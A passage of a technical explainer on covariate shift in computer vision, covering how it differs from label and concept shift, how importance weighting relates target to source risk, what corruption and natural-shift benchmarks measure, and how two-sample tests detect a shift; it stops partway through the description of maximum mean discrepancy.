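# Covariate shift in computer vision: how it lowers accuracy, how it is detected, and whether reweighting, augmentation or new data repairs it

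## What covariate shift means for a vision system

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a machine-learning model receives in use differ from those it was trained on, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. In computer vision the inputs are images, and a common example is a model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also gives the examples of a camera that starts to produce blurred pictures and a sensor mounting that wears out and vibrates. Such changes are easy to miss before release because engineers usually test a model on images from the same collection as the training images.

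### Training, testing and the single-distribution assumption

A computer represents an image as an array of numbers, usually one or three per pixel. A classifier is a function f that takes such an array, x, and returns a label, y, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A detector returns a set of boxes with a label on each, and the same theory covers it if y stands for the whole set. To build f, engineers choose a family of functions with adjustable parameters (today nearly always a neural network), collect images with known labels, and use an optimization procedure to adjust the parameters until the outputs agree with the labels.

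Agreement needs a measure. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the output gets worse; in the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. What the engineers would like to make small is the expected risk, the average loss over the whole distribution of images and labels in use:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

They cannot compute it, since most of those images do not exist yet. So they minimize the average loss over the n training examples they have,

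(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

a procedure known as empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Then they measure the loss again on test images that played no part in training, because a flexible model can simply memorize its training examples.

All of this works if the training images, the test images and the images in use are independent draws from one distribution. The average loss on the test images is then an unbiased estimate of the expected risk, and it gets more precise as the test set grows. If the images in use come from a different distribution, the average training loss becomes a biased estimate of the risk in use. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) points out that a small training loss then does not guarantee a small risk. A larger test set from the old collection only gives a more precise estimate of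 the risk on the old distribution.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Amos Storkey opens a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, with the example of a camera company that has developed pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for other makes. Whether the company should worry depends on what differs between the two settings.

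Call the distribution behind the training data the source, p, and the one met in use the target, q. Each is a joint distribution over images and labels, and any joint distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The factor p(x) describes how often each image occurs, and p(y|x) gives the probability of each label for a given image. Covariate shift occurs when q(x) differs from p(x) but q(y|x) equals p(y|x). The standard example in vision is a new camera, which takes sharper or darker pictures than the old one but doesn't change how a person would label any given picture.

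"Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable, and the term "covariate shift" comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira. His *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) dealt with sample surveys and designed experiments, and showed that reweighting the observations helps when the model is too simple to express the truth. Shimodaira later recalled coining the term for the paper's title. When a colleague asked at a workshop why it was called that, he concluded that the name had failed to convey the context. (The "internal covariate shift" of batch normalization, a 2015 technique for training neural networks, is a separate matter: it refers to the changing inputs of a network's inner layers during training.)

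Label shift starts from the other way of splitting the joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y). The frequency of the labels changes while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same, as when a disease becomes rarer but diseased lungs look just as they did. Take a faint shadow that is ten times as common on the X-rays of patients with pneumonia as on those of patients without it. In a hospital where 34% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule puts the probability of pneumonia given that shadow at about 84%. Where 1% have it, the probability is about 9%. Because p(y|x) has changed, this is not covariate shift. Papers sometimes misstate this distinction. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) formally defines label shift with p(y|x) held constant, instead of the standard p(x|y), which would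 make it a kind of covariate shift.

In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes because the meaning of the labels changes. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* contains an unusually clear example. It redefined the positive class for chest X-rays from a hospital trust in Leeds to include other kinds of pneumonia as well as COVID-19, so an X-ray of ordinary pneumonia went from negative to positive while the image stayed the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe less clear-cut cases, in which hospitals in one project use slightly different grading scales or trainees do the labelling in place of senior radiologists. They see no clear remedy without assumptions about how the labelling rule changed, and expect that part of the data may have to be relabelled. Covariate and label shift are easier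 to correct because one factor of the joint distribution stays the same and a correction can rely on it. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction.

### Inside and outside the source support

Covariate shift covers two situations that call for very different treatment. The distinction depends on the support of the source distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. More precisely, an image belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it has positive probability.

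Start with a target that lies entirely inside the source support, so that only the proportions differ. Say 80% of the training images show daytime streets and 20% show night, while in use the proportions are reversed. The importance weight of an image,

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

expresses how much more common it is in the target than in the source. If day and night images are otherwise the same in both settings, each night image has weight 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each day image has weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Now suppose the model errs on 2% of day images and 12% of night images. Its error rate is 4% on the source and 10% on the target. Weighting the source errors gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 2% + 0.2 × 4 × 12%, which is also 10%. This is no accident. Since p(x) times w(x) equals q(x), a weighted average over source examples estimates the target risk, provided that p(y|x) is the same in both. Nobody had to label a new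 night picture to get that number.

If a tenth of the target images show thick fog and none of the training images do, p(x) is zero for the foggy images, and computing their weight means dividing by zero. Gogolashvili and colleagues exclude this case by assuming absolute continuity, which requires any set of images with zero probability in the source to have zero probability in the target too. Choosing a large weight instead would not help, because there is no foggy training image to apply it to. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved that in such cases the weighted average is below the true risk for every model, provided the loss is always positive, as cross-entropy is. The average is too low because it leaves out the foggy images. If the model fails on half of them, it omits five percentage points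 of error.

Fang and colleagues consider it more common nowadays for target data to extend beyond the source support, because of biases in data collection. They also warn that the usual statistical tests for a shift are poor at distinguishing this case from one where the target stays within the source support, since the tests will detect a shift in both.

For photographs, "outside the support" in practice means the region where the training images offer little or no evidence, because too few of them were taken under similar conditions. Where that region begins is partly a matter of judgement. More literal definitions are not much use. Hardly any two photographs match pixel for pixel, so requiring an exact match would put almost every target image outside. Requiring only a nonzero probability would put almost none outside, because random sensor noise gives nearly any array of pixels some minuscule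 probability, and the weight is then finite but extremely large.

The problem affects the definition of covariate shift as well as the weights. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the source value of p(y|x) is arbitrary outside the source support, because changing it there leaves the source distribution unchanged. If foggy images cannot occur in the source, the question of whether their labels have changed since training has no answer, and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from concept shift. Shai Ben-David made a related criticism earlier, in the closing chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, calling the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" without some restriction on the possible labelling rules. Suppose every training image has the label 1, every target image has the label 0, and no image occurs in both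 sets. A single labelling rule then fits both sets, so the assumption holds, but nothing learned from the training set helps on the target set.

Solving this problem requires an extra assumption, usually that similar images tend to have the same label. Chen and Xia build a similar assumption into their measure of concept shift. They pair source inputs with target inputs by optimal transport, which keeps the paired inputs as close together as possible overall, and then compare the labels within each pair. This makes the measure well defined and possible to estimate from data, but its value depends on which images count as close.

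### When the relation between image and label stays fixed

Even inside the support, the assumption that p(y|x) stays the same can fail for images in ways that are hard to see. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would change the outline of a tumour that a radiologist draws on a scan, but not a biopsy result, because the disease gave rise to both the scan and the result. When people read the label off the image, p(y|x) stays the same as long as they follow the same rule, even if the patients change. When the label records a fact about the patient or the street, a consistent labelling rule is not enough to keep p(y|x) the same.

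Let z be the physical reality in front of the camera, which the image measures imperfectly. If the label depends on z and not on the picture, then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|z) p(z|x), summed over z, with p(z|x) proportional to p(x|z) p(z).

The term p(x|z) depends on the camera, the light and the weather, while p(z) depends on the place. If the image shows every detail of the scene that matters for the label, neither term affects the label's probability given the image. For example, a sharp daylight photograph of a person on a crossing shows a pedestrian in any town. If the image leaves some of those details uncertain, both terms affect that probability.

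In fog, an image may not show whether a pedestrian is present, so p(y|x) can depend on where the image was taken. Suppose an image shows only a grey blur with the edge of a road at the bottom. On a country lane, perhaps one such scene in a hundred hides a pedestrian, so the probability of a pedestrian given this image is 0.01. Outside a school at closing time, the probability given the same image might be 0.2. A model that learned from fog on country lanes and then runs near schools faces a changed p(y|x), so the change is not covariate shift.

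Suppose instead that the mix of hidden scenes is the same in both settings, and the probability is 0.05 in each. The covariate shift assumption then holds exactly, because it requires only that the relation between image and label stay fixed, not that the image determine the label. Even the best possible model can only assign a 5% chance to a pedestrian being present, and reweighting or retraining cannot recover a person the camera did not record.

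The relation between image and label also depends on how the annotators work. If they mark only the people they can make out, they label the grey image "no pedestrian" everywhere, and this convention fixes the relation. A detector can then match every label and still miss someone in the road. If the labels come from another sensor, or from video frames taken a moment later, they record whether a pedestrian was actually there, and the relation again depends on the place.

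The new camera needs the same caution because it can change p(y|x). This happens if, for example, it renders a reddish skin lesion with the same pixel values that the old camera gave a brown one, so that the same array represents two different lesions. Storkey puts changes in the mapping from scene to image in a separate category called domain shift. Castro and colleagues likewise distinguish "acquisition shift" (a new scanner or protocol) from "population shift", their counterpart to covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues use the term covariate shift more loosely to include new scanners, and so does *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). The looser usage is reasonable as long as the new device still records whatever the label depends on and doesn't make old pixel values ambiguous. That is probably true for a modest change in contrast, but it needs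 checking for a much cheaper camera.

### Why real shifts are usually mixed

Moving to a new hospital usually changes several factors at once. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. The average patient age was 63 at Mount Sinai, 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana, and the frequency of pneumonia was 34.2%, 1.2% and 1.0% respectively. The labelling methods also differed. Curators read the written reports in Indiana, the NIH used a proprietary language-processing system, and the researchers trained their own program for Mount Sinai on 405 reports they had labelled by hand. The images differed enough that a neural network correctly identified the hospital system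 for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays.

A pneumonia model trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance.) Much of this gap comes from the difference in pneumonia prevalence between the two training hospitals, so the gap does not show that covariate shift lowered accuracy. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, the model's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its Indiana score, which is based on just 39 pneumonia cases, was no worse than either.

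When a driving system moves to a new city, the buildings and the light are different, which changes p(x). There may be more cyclists, which changes p(y). The local annotation team may also count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian where the old team counted a cyclist, which changes p(y|x).

Misdiagnosing a shift can make a model worse, because each remedy suits a particular kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues note that lightly recalibrating a model's outputs can often correct for a change in prevalence, the proportion of patients who are ill, but may badly damage the model's calibration if the images have changed instead. The two are easy to confuse because a new scanner can alter the distribution of a model's outputs much as a change in prevalence does.

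## How a change in inputs lowers accuracy

Covariate shift changes the images a trained model receives but not the function it applies to them, so any resulting loss of accuracy must come from the images. The new data may contain more of the images that the model already handled badly, images unlike any in the training set, or images too degraded for anyone to label reliably. A model too simple to fit all conditions may also have fit mainly those common in training, and so lose accuracy when others become more frequent. These causes call for different remedies, but an accuracy figure alone does not distinguish them.

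### More weight on the images a model gets wrong

Let L(x) be the model's expected loss on an image x:

L(x) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) | x ]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, L(x) is the probability that the model gets x wrong. L(x) has the same value in the source and the target, since neither f nor p(y|x) changes. For a target inside the source support, the target risk R_q is the weighted source average from the previous section, E_p[ w(x) L(x) ], a rewriting that *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) describes as "a classic trick". The weights average exactly 1 over the source, because p(x) times w(x) equals q(x), which sums to 1. Subtracting the source risk R_p then gives

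R_q − R_p = E_p[ w(x) L(x) ] − E_p[ w(x) ] E_p[ L(x) ] = Cov_p( w(x), L(x) )

The change in risk from source to target equals the covariance, under the source distribution, between the ratio of an image's target density to its source density and the model's loss on that image.

Take a model that is 98% accurate by day and 80% accurate at night. On a source with 90% day images it scores 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%. If half the target images show night, it scores 89.0%. The day images have weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the night images have weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. The covariance is

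0.9 × (0.56 − 1) × 2% + 0.1 × (5 − 1) × 20% = −0.8 + 8.0 = 7.2 percentage points,

which is exactly the drop from 96.2% to 89.0%. The model is no worse at night than it ever was. Its night errors were always there, but the source test set contained too few night images for them to matter much.

A larger shift can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the model is 98% accurate on both sunny and overcast days, and the share of overcast images rises from 10% to 90%. Overcast images now have weight 9, but accuracy stays at 98% because the average loss is the same in both conditions and so doesn't covary with the weights. A detector that only compares images would still flag the shift. If the shift is towards easier images, accuracy rises.

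The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a limit on the damage:

|R_q − R_p| ≤ sd_p(w) × sd_p(L)

The first factor measures the size of the shift and the second measures how unevenly the model performs. In the day and night example they are 1.33 and 5.4 points, and their product is again 7.2. The loss equals the bound here because there are only two kinds of image. With many kinds, the images that become more common are usually a mixture of easy and hard ones, so the loss is smaller than the bound.

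In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested shifts whose size they could compute. They trained a normalizing flow, a generative model that gives the exact probability density of any image, for each of three classes (cats, dogs and wild animals), and used images from these flows as their data. They computed the size of each shift as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Changing the class mix from equal shares to as much as 70/20/10 produced a divergence of up to 0.293, but accuracy stayed between 97.4% and 97.7%. Gaussian noise with a comparable divergence cut accuracy to about 77%. Across all the shifts, a straight-line fit on divergence explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy loss.

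Strictly, the harmless change in class mix in this experiment is label shift. It is also very nearly covariate shift, because p(y|x) barely changes when the class mix changes. The best possible classifier would err on only 0.23% of these images, so the image almost determines the label. The flat accuracy suggests that the classifiers were about equally good at all three classes.

### A compromise that suited the source

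The 80% accuracy at night may itself be a result of the source mix. Suppose the engineers' family of models is so limited that it offers only two useful options:

| | Day | Night | Source (90% day) | Target (50% day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 80% | 96.2% | 89.0% |
| Model B | 94% | 92% | 93.8% | 93.0% |

Empirical risk minimization selects model A, which is the best choice when more than 75% of the images show daytime scenes. On the target data, model B would be 4 points more accurate. So 4.0 of the 7.2 points lost come from choosing a model that suits the training mix instead of the target mix, and the other 3.2 would be lost even with the best model in this family.

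A model is misspecified when its family forces this kind of compromise. If the family also contained a model with 98% accuracy by day and 92% at night, ordinary training with enough data would find it under either mix, and no compromise would be needed. *Stratified Learning* (2021) summarizes the corresponding result from Shimodaira's paper, which is that a fit that weights each example by w(x) converges to the minimizer of the target risk as the data grow.

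Covariate shift also affects settings that engineers tune by hand. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) deals with regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Engineers usually choose the penalty's strength by testing on held-out source images. The more the target distribution differs from the source distribution, the further that choice can be from the best one for the target.

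Poor accuracy at night does not prove that a model is misspecified. A large network may have enough capacity for night scenes but have seen too few of them in training. Under the same covariate shift, such a network needs more night images, whereas a model too simple to fit all the scenes needs a different trade-off between night and other scenes, or a more flexible model class.

### Images outside the source support

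The identity covers only the part of the target that lies inside the source support. If a share α of the target images falls outside, and the model's risk on those is R_out, the change in risk becomes

R_q − R_p = (1 − α) Cov_p(w, L) + α (R_out − R_p),

where w now compares the source with the inside part of the target. Take the earlier case of thick fog in a tenth of the target images, half of which the model gets wrong, and let the rest be half day and half night. The first term contributes 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.5 points and the second 0.1 × (50 − 3.8) = 4.6 points. Accuracy falls to 85.1%.

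Source data can in principle be used to estimate the first term, because they include some labelled examples of every kind of image that term covers, but they place no bound on R_out. Training adjusts a network's parameters only through its outputs on training images, and many parameter settings give the same outputs on those images but different outputs on images of fog. The optimizer sometimes reaches a setting that extrapolates well, but which setting it reaches depends on the architecture, the starting point and the order of the data.

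A network may have learned a cue that worked only in the source data. It bases its predictions on internal features φ(x), which leave out much of the image. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays the same, but p(y|φ(x)) can change because it averages over all the images that share those features, and the mix of those images can change. Suppose 90% of the snowy pictures from one wildlife camera show a fox, and the network's features register the snow more strongly than the animal. At a new site, only 20% of the snowy pictures show a fox. People can still identify the animal in each picture, but predicting a fox from the snow alone is now wrong for 80% of the snowy pictures.

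Testing on more source images will not reveal that a cue fails on target images, because the cue still holds in the source. The pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues could use the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue, but this did not help on X-rays from Indiana. A cue can also fail on images within the support of the training data, if exceptions to it were rare in training and are more common in the target.

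### Images that have lost information

Even a perfect model makes errors on images that do not settle the label. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, the expected loss at an image splits exactly into two parts. If f(y|x) is the probability the model gives to label y, then

L(x) = H( p(y|x) ) + KL( p(y|x) ‖ f(y|x) )

The first term is the entropy of the true label probabilities, which no model can reduce. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. On the foggy street from the previous section, where the chance of a pedestrian is 5%, even a perfect model would incur an average loss of about 0.20 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), compared with almost zero for a clear picture. If such images become more common, the risk rises even for a perfect model.

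Nobody can measure the two terms separately on ordinary photographs, because p(y|x) is unknown. Khorasani and colleagues were able to measure them because their flows define p(y|x). The irreducible part averaged 0.012 nats for the animal pictures and 0.10 nats for a 1,000-class set of 64 × 64 pixel images, where even the best possible classifier would err about 4% of the time. Dividing the 20-point loss under noise in the same way would require knowing the irreducible part for the noisy images.

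A cruder test, which works on real photographs, applies a change that destroys no information, such as turning the picture upside down. If accuracy falls while the right answer stays the same, the model is at fault.

### How benchmarks measure the loss

Most corruption tests follow ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, describe its design. It takes the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and applies 15 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion) at five severities each. Its main score is the mean corruption error,

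mCE = (1/|C|) Σ_c [ Σ_s E(f, c, s) / Σ_s E(baseline, c, s) ],

where C is the set of corruptions and E is the error rate under corruption c at severity s. Dividing by the error of a baseline model, originally the 2012 network AlexNet, keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

A second score, the relative corruption error, subtracts each model's error on clean images before taking the ratio. Suppose a model's error rises from 20% on clean images to an average of 45% under some corruption, while the baseline's rises from 45% to 75%. The ordinary ratio is 45/75 = 0.60, which looks like a large gain in robustness. The relative ratio is 25/30 = 0.83, which is closer to 1 because much of the model's advantage was already present on clean images.

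Every corrupted image is made from a clean original, so differences between photographs cannot explain the drop in accuracy. However, the target distribution is artificial, with glass blur as common as JPEG compression and severity 5 as common as severity 1. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) interprets such images as rare conditions of the original distribution that the test makes common. It reports accuracy losses often as large as 30–40% in work up to mid-2021. To predict the loss at a particular site, an engineer would have to weight each corruption and severity by how often it is expected there.

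The severity scale is also a problem. *RSPDBench* (2026), a benchmark for satellite images, criticizes an earlier one for using ImageNet-C-style severities with no link to sensor specifications, so "severity 3" does not correspond to any noise level in a satellite's data sheet.

Natural-shift suites use images collected in different places. The best known is WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021. In its Camelyon17 task, a model learns to recognize tumour tissue in microscope images from three hospitals and is tested on images from another. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from about 93% on new images from the training hospitals to about 70% on images from the other hospital. In the iWildCam task, a model identifies the species in camera-trap pictures from new locations. The macro F1 score, which weights rare and common species equally, fell from about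 47 to 31. These early results came from networks that are small by today's standards. Like most real shifts, these combine several changes. A new camera site, for example, changes which animals appear as well as the background.

A model that does well on shifted images may simply be a better model all round. Effective robustness, which Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, is meant to remove that part:

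effective robustness = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on standard data)

Here β is a line fitted to the accuracies of many ordinarily trained models on the two test sets. The fit uses the logit scale, log(a/(1 − a)), where the points lie closer to a straight line. Suppose the fitted line subtracts 1 from the logit. A model with 80% standard accuracy should then score 59.5% on the shifted data, and one with 90% should score 76.8%. If the first model scores 65%, its effective robustness is 5.5 points. If the second scores 76.8%, its effective robustness is zero, but it is still the better model to deploy because it is 11.8 points more accurate on the shifted data.

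The result depends on the models used to fit the line. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, also point to earlier work in which pretraining and the choice of reference distribution altered the relation. (Which training data put a model above the line is a question for the section on data collection.)

Doerksen and Kerner (2026), in *EarthShift*, apply the measure to satellite images. Their benchmark pairs datasets that differ in source, period, place or sensor, according to *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026). No model performed best on every kind of shift. With full fine-tuning, each of the top three models ranked first on only one or two kinds, so a single robustness ranking would be a poor guide to choosing a model for a new region or sensor.

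### Measurements from 2026

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It applied 42 corruptions at three severities each and 7 on/off changes, for a total of 133 settings, without changing the questions or answer keys. The main results cover nine models on 869 questions from MMBench, a test of visual perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

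On MMBench, between 64% and 90% of the low-severity corruptions lowered accuracy by at most one point, depending on the model. A few settings did far more damage, with worst-case drops of 26 to 34 points from clean accuracies of 85–91%. How bad an image looked was a poor guide to the loss in accuracy. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the lowest level of glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. Higher levels of glass blur sometimes did less damage than the lowest, which is hard to explain by lost detail. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such distortions disrupt the small patches into which these models divide an image, but they did not test this directly.

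Turning the pictures upside down lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. Both changes are reversible, so the images lost no information, which suggests that the drop comes from the models. But part of it may come from errors in the benchmark, because the answer key stayed the same. If a question asks which object is on top or what colour a car is, the change can make the old answer wrong.

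MMMU-Pro also depends less on images than MMBench does. Removing the images lowered scores by an average of 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro and 46.7 on MMBench, so a small drop on MMMU-Pro is weak evidence of robust vision.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, studied four older models from OpenAI's CLIP family and two from Meta's DINOv2 family. These models turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use. The study applied nine common edits to images at a range of strengths. A CLIP classifier not trained on ImageNet labels had an accuracy of 68.4% on unedited ImageNet pictures. It lost 9.4 points under glass blur, 8.3 under defocus blur and 1.1 under contrast changes. A classifier trained on top of the largest DINOv2 model started at 86.6% and lost 3.7, 4.4 and 0.2 points under the same three edits.

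The losses also depended on the dataset. Frost lowered the accuracy of the same two types of classifier by 7.0 and 3.0 points on ImageNet, but by 12.7 and 9.1 points on Food101, a set of images of dishes. Perhaps frost hides the textures that distinguish one dish from another.

In dense prediction, where a model labels every pixel, the damage grows with the severity of the corruption. In *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction*, Zhuge, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a model built on Meta's DINOv3 on five tasks under the ImageNet-C corruptions. One task was segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a kind of object. They scored it by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. The model scored 84.5 on uncorrupted images.

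| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 82.3 | 76.0 | 47.5 |
| Zoom blur | 71.3 | 59.7 | 47.6 |
| Defocus blur | 83.3 | 79.5 | 71.0 |
| Fog | 83.5 | 82.4 | 77.9 |
| JPEG compression | 83.9 | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Noise had little effect on the score at low severity but made it collapse at higher severity, so noise would have ranked among the minor problems in a test at severity 1 alone. Zoom blur lowered the score by 13 points even at severity 1. It also smears objects beyond their original outlines while the labels stay in place, so some of the measured drop may again come from labels that no longer match the image.

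The effect of a corruption also depends on the task, so the same corrupted image can barely affect one output of a system and severely degrade another. For surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces), the average error rose from 13.6 degrees on clean images to 33.4 under the strongest noise, but only to 22.6 under the strongest zoom blur.

Zhuge and colleagues also compared their model with TaskDiffusion, a 2025 system. A plain DINOv3 baseline and TaskDiffusion had similar segmentation scores on clean images, 82.6 and 81.2. At severity 5, averaged over all 15 corruptions, they scored 65.4 and 57.0, a gap that would have been hard to predict from the clean scores. The adapted DINOv3 model scored highest on the corrupted images, at 68.1, but across all five tasks it lost a larger share of its clean performance than the baseline did (24.7% against 17.5%).

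Many predictions can also change while accuracy falls only slightly. Wei and colleagues compared each model's prediction on a clean image with its prediction on an altered version of the same image. The loss of accuracy equals the share of predictions that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. If 60 predictions in 1,000 become wrong and 40 become right, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, though a tenth of the predictions have changed. The model's confidence in a correct prediction can also fall so far that the system rejects it, which does not affect accuracy.

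Researchers tested 44 classifiers to see whether synthetic corruption predicts which images a model will misclassify when they are photographed from a screen or a paper print. For each image that a model classified correctly when clean, they averaged the probability it gave to the true class over 18 corrupted versions. Under mild recapture conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print. The 20% with the lowest model confidence on the clean image contained 58% and 36%.

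Replacing each image's score with that of another image of the same class removed most of the score's predictive power, so the weakness depends on the individual image as well as its class. The method needs labels, and under the most extreme print conditions its ranking was barely better than chance.

### Whether larger models are more robust

Larger models usually get more corrupted images right, but mostly because they get more clean images right. Their accuracy does not reliably drop less between clean and corrupted images. Wang and colleagues tested a range of earlier networks and similarly concluded that robustness did not necessarily grow with model size or the amount of training data, and that the gains from scale were negligible given the extra computation.

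The results of Saxena and colleagues can be used to compare newer models within three families. Each mean drop below is the model's mean relative corruption error multiplied by the accuracy it gains from seeing the image, both taken from their published figures.

| Model | Clean accuracy, MMBench | Mean drop, MMBench | Worst drop, MMBench | Mean drop, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 88.4% | 1.9 | 26.3 | −0.5 |
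| Qwen3-VL 8B | 90.2% | 2.5 | 30.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 90.7% | 1.7 | 29.4 | 2.1 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 86.3% | 3.5 | 30.5 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 89.1% | 3.3 | 31.7 | 2.3 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 86.6% | 2.7 | 29.4 | 0.8 |
| Molmo2 4B | 88.5% | 2.4 | 33.1 | 0.6 |
| Molmo2 8B | 88.4% | 2.1 | 33.9 | 0.1 |

(B stands for billions of parameters; drops are in percentage points.)

On MMBench, the largest model in each family has the smallest mean drop, but by less than a point, and the worst drops show no clear benefit from size. Model family matters more than size, as the 4B Qwen model lost less on average than the 14B InternVL model. On MMMU-Pro, the largest Qwen model lost the most of its family, probably because it had gained the most from seeing the image: 17.0 points, compared with 7.1 for the 4B version. The 30B model is also a doubtful test of size, since it uses only about 3 billion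 of its parameters at a time. These results don't establish whether size helps the largest proprietary models.

Liu and colleagues found that when an image changed, its embedding generally shifted further in larger CLIP models but less in the larger DINOv2 model. The two families differ in training method, which may matter more than size. The comparison does not measure accuracy, and an embedding can shift somewhat without changing the predicted label.

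Blur can lower accuracy only slightly. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images that a 7-billion-parameter model and a 500-million-parameter model had both handled correctly, and each model then got three wrong. With so few errors, the test could easily have missed a real difference between the models. The larger model was also running in a compressed 4-bit form, which by itself added three points of sensitivity to blur in a separate check.

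## Detecting a shift in a batch of images

The accuracy losses described so far were measured on labelled test sets. In deployment, labels often arrive late or not at all, but engineers can still compare the images. They use a two-sample test to check whether a batch of recent images, known as a window, differs from a set of source images by more than chance would explain.

### From two sets of images to a p-value

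The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside n reference images from the source that played no part in training. Networks tend to be more confident on their own training images, so using those as the reference could cause an alarm without any shift.
2. Collect a window of m images from deployment.
3. Reduce every image in both sets to K numbers, using the same function for all of them. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and K might be 32.
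4. Compute a statistic that measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are.
5. Compute the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least this large if both sets came from one distribution. If it is below a chosen significance level α, usually 0.05, raise an alarm.

With α at 0.05, about 5% of unshifted windows cause a false alarm. Over 30 independent windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, so a monitor that runs every day needs a lower α. The power of a test is the share of shifted windows it detects. Even a trivial difference gives a small p-value when both sets are big enough, so a small p-value does not mean the shift is large.

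The reduction in step 3 matters because two-sample tests lose power when the data have thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the images vary most. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and its compressed code can serve as the K numbers.

### Three two-sample tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test handles one dimension at a time. Let F_p(z) be the share of reference images whose value is at most z, and F_q(z) the same share in the window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

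Z = sup_z | F_p(z) − F_q(z) |

K dimensions give K p-values, and the smallest of them may be low by luck. The Bonferroni correction therefore raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which is 0.005 for ten dimensions. This is valid however the dimensions depend on each other, but it is stricter than necessary when they are closely related. For large samples, the gap needed for an alarm is approximately

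Z* ≈ √( ½ ln(2K/α) ) × √( 1/n + 1/m )

With ten dimensions and 10,000 reference images, Z* is 0.17 for a window of 100 images, 0.057 for 1,000 and 0.024 for 10,000.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the dimensions at once. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two points, such as κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), with σ usually set to the median distance between points. If the x are reference images and the x′ are from the window, the estimate is

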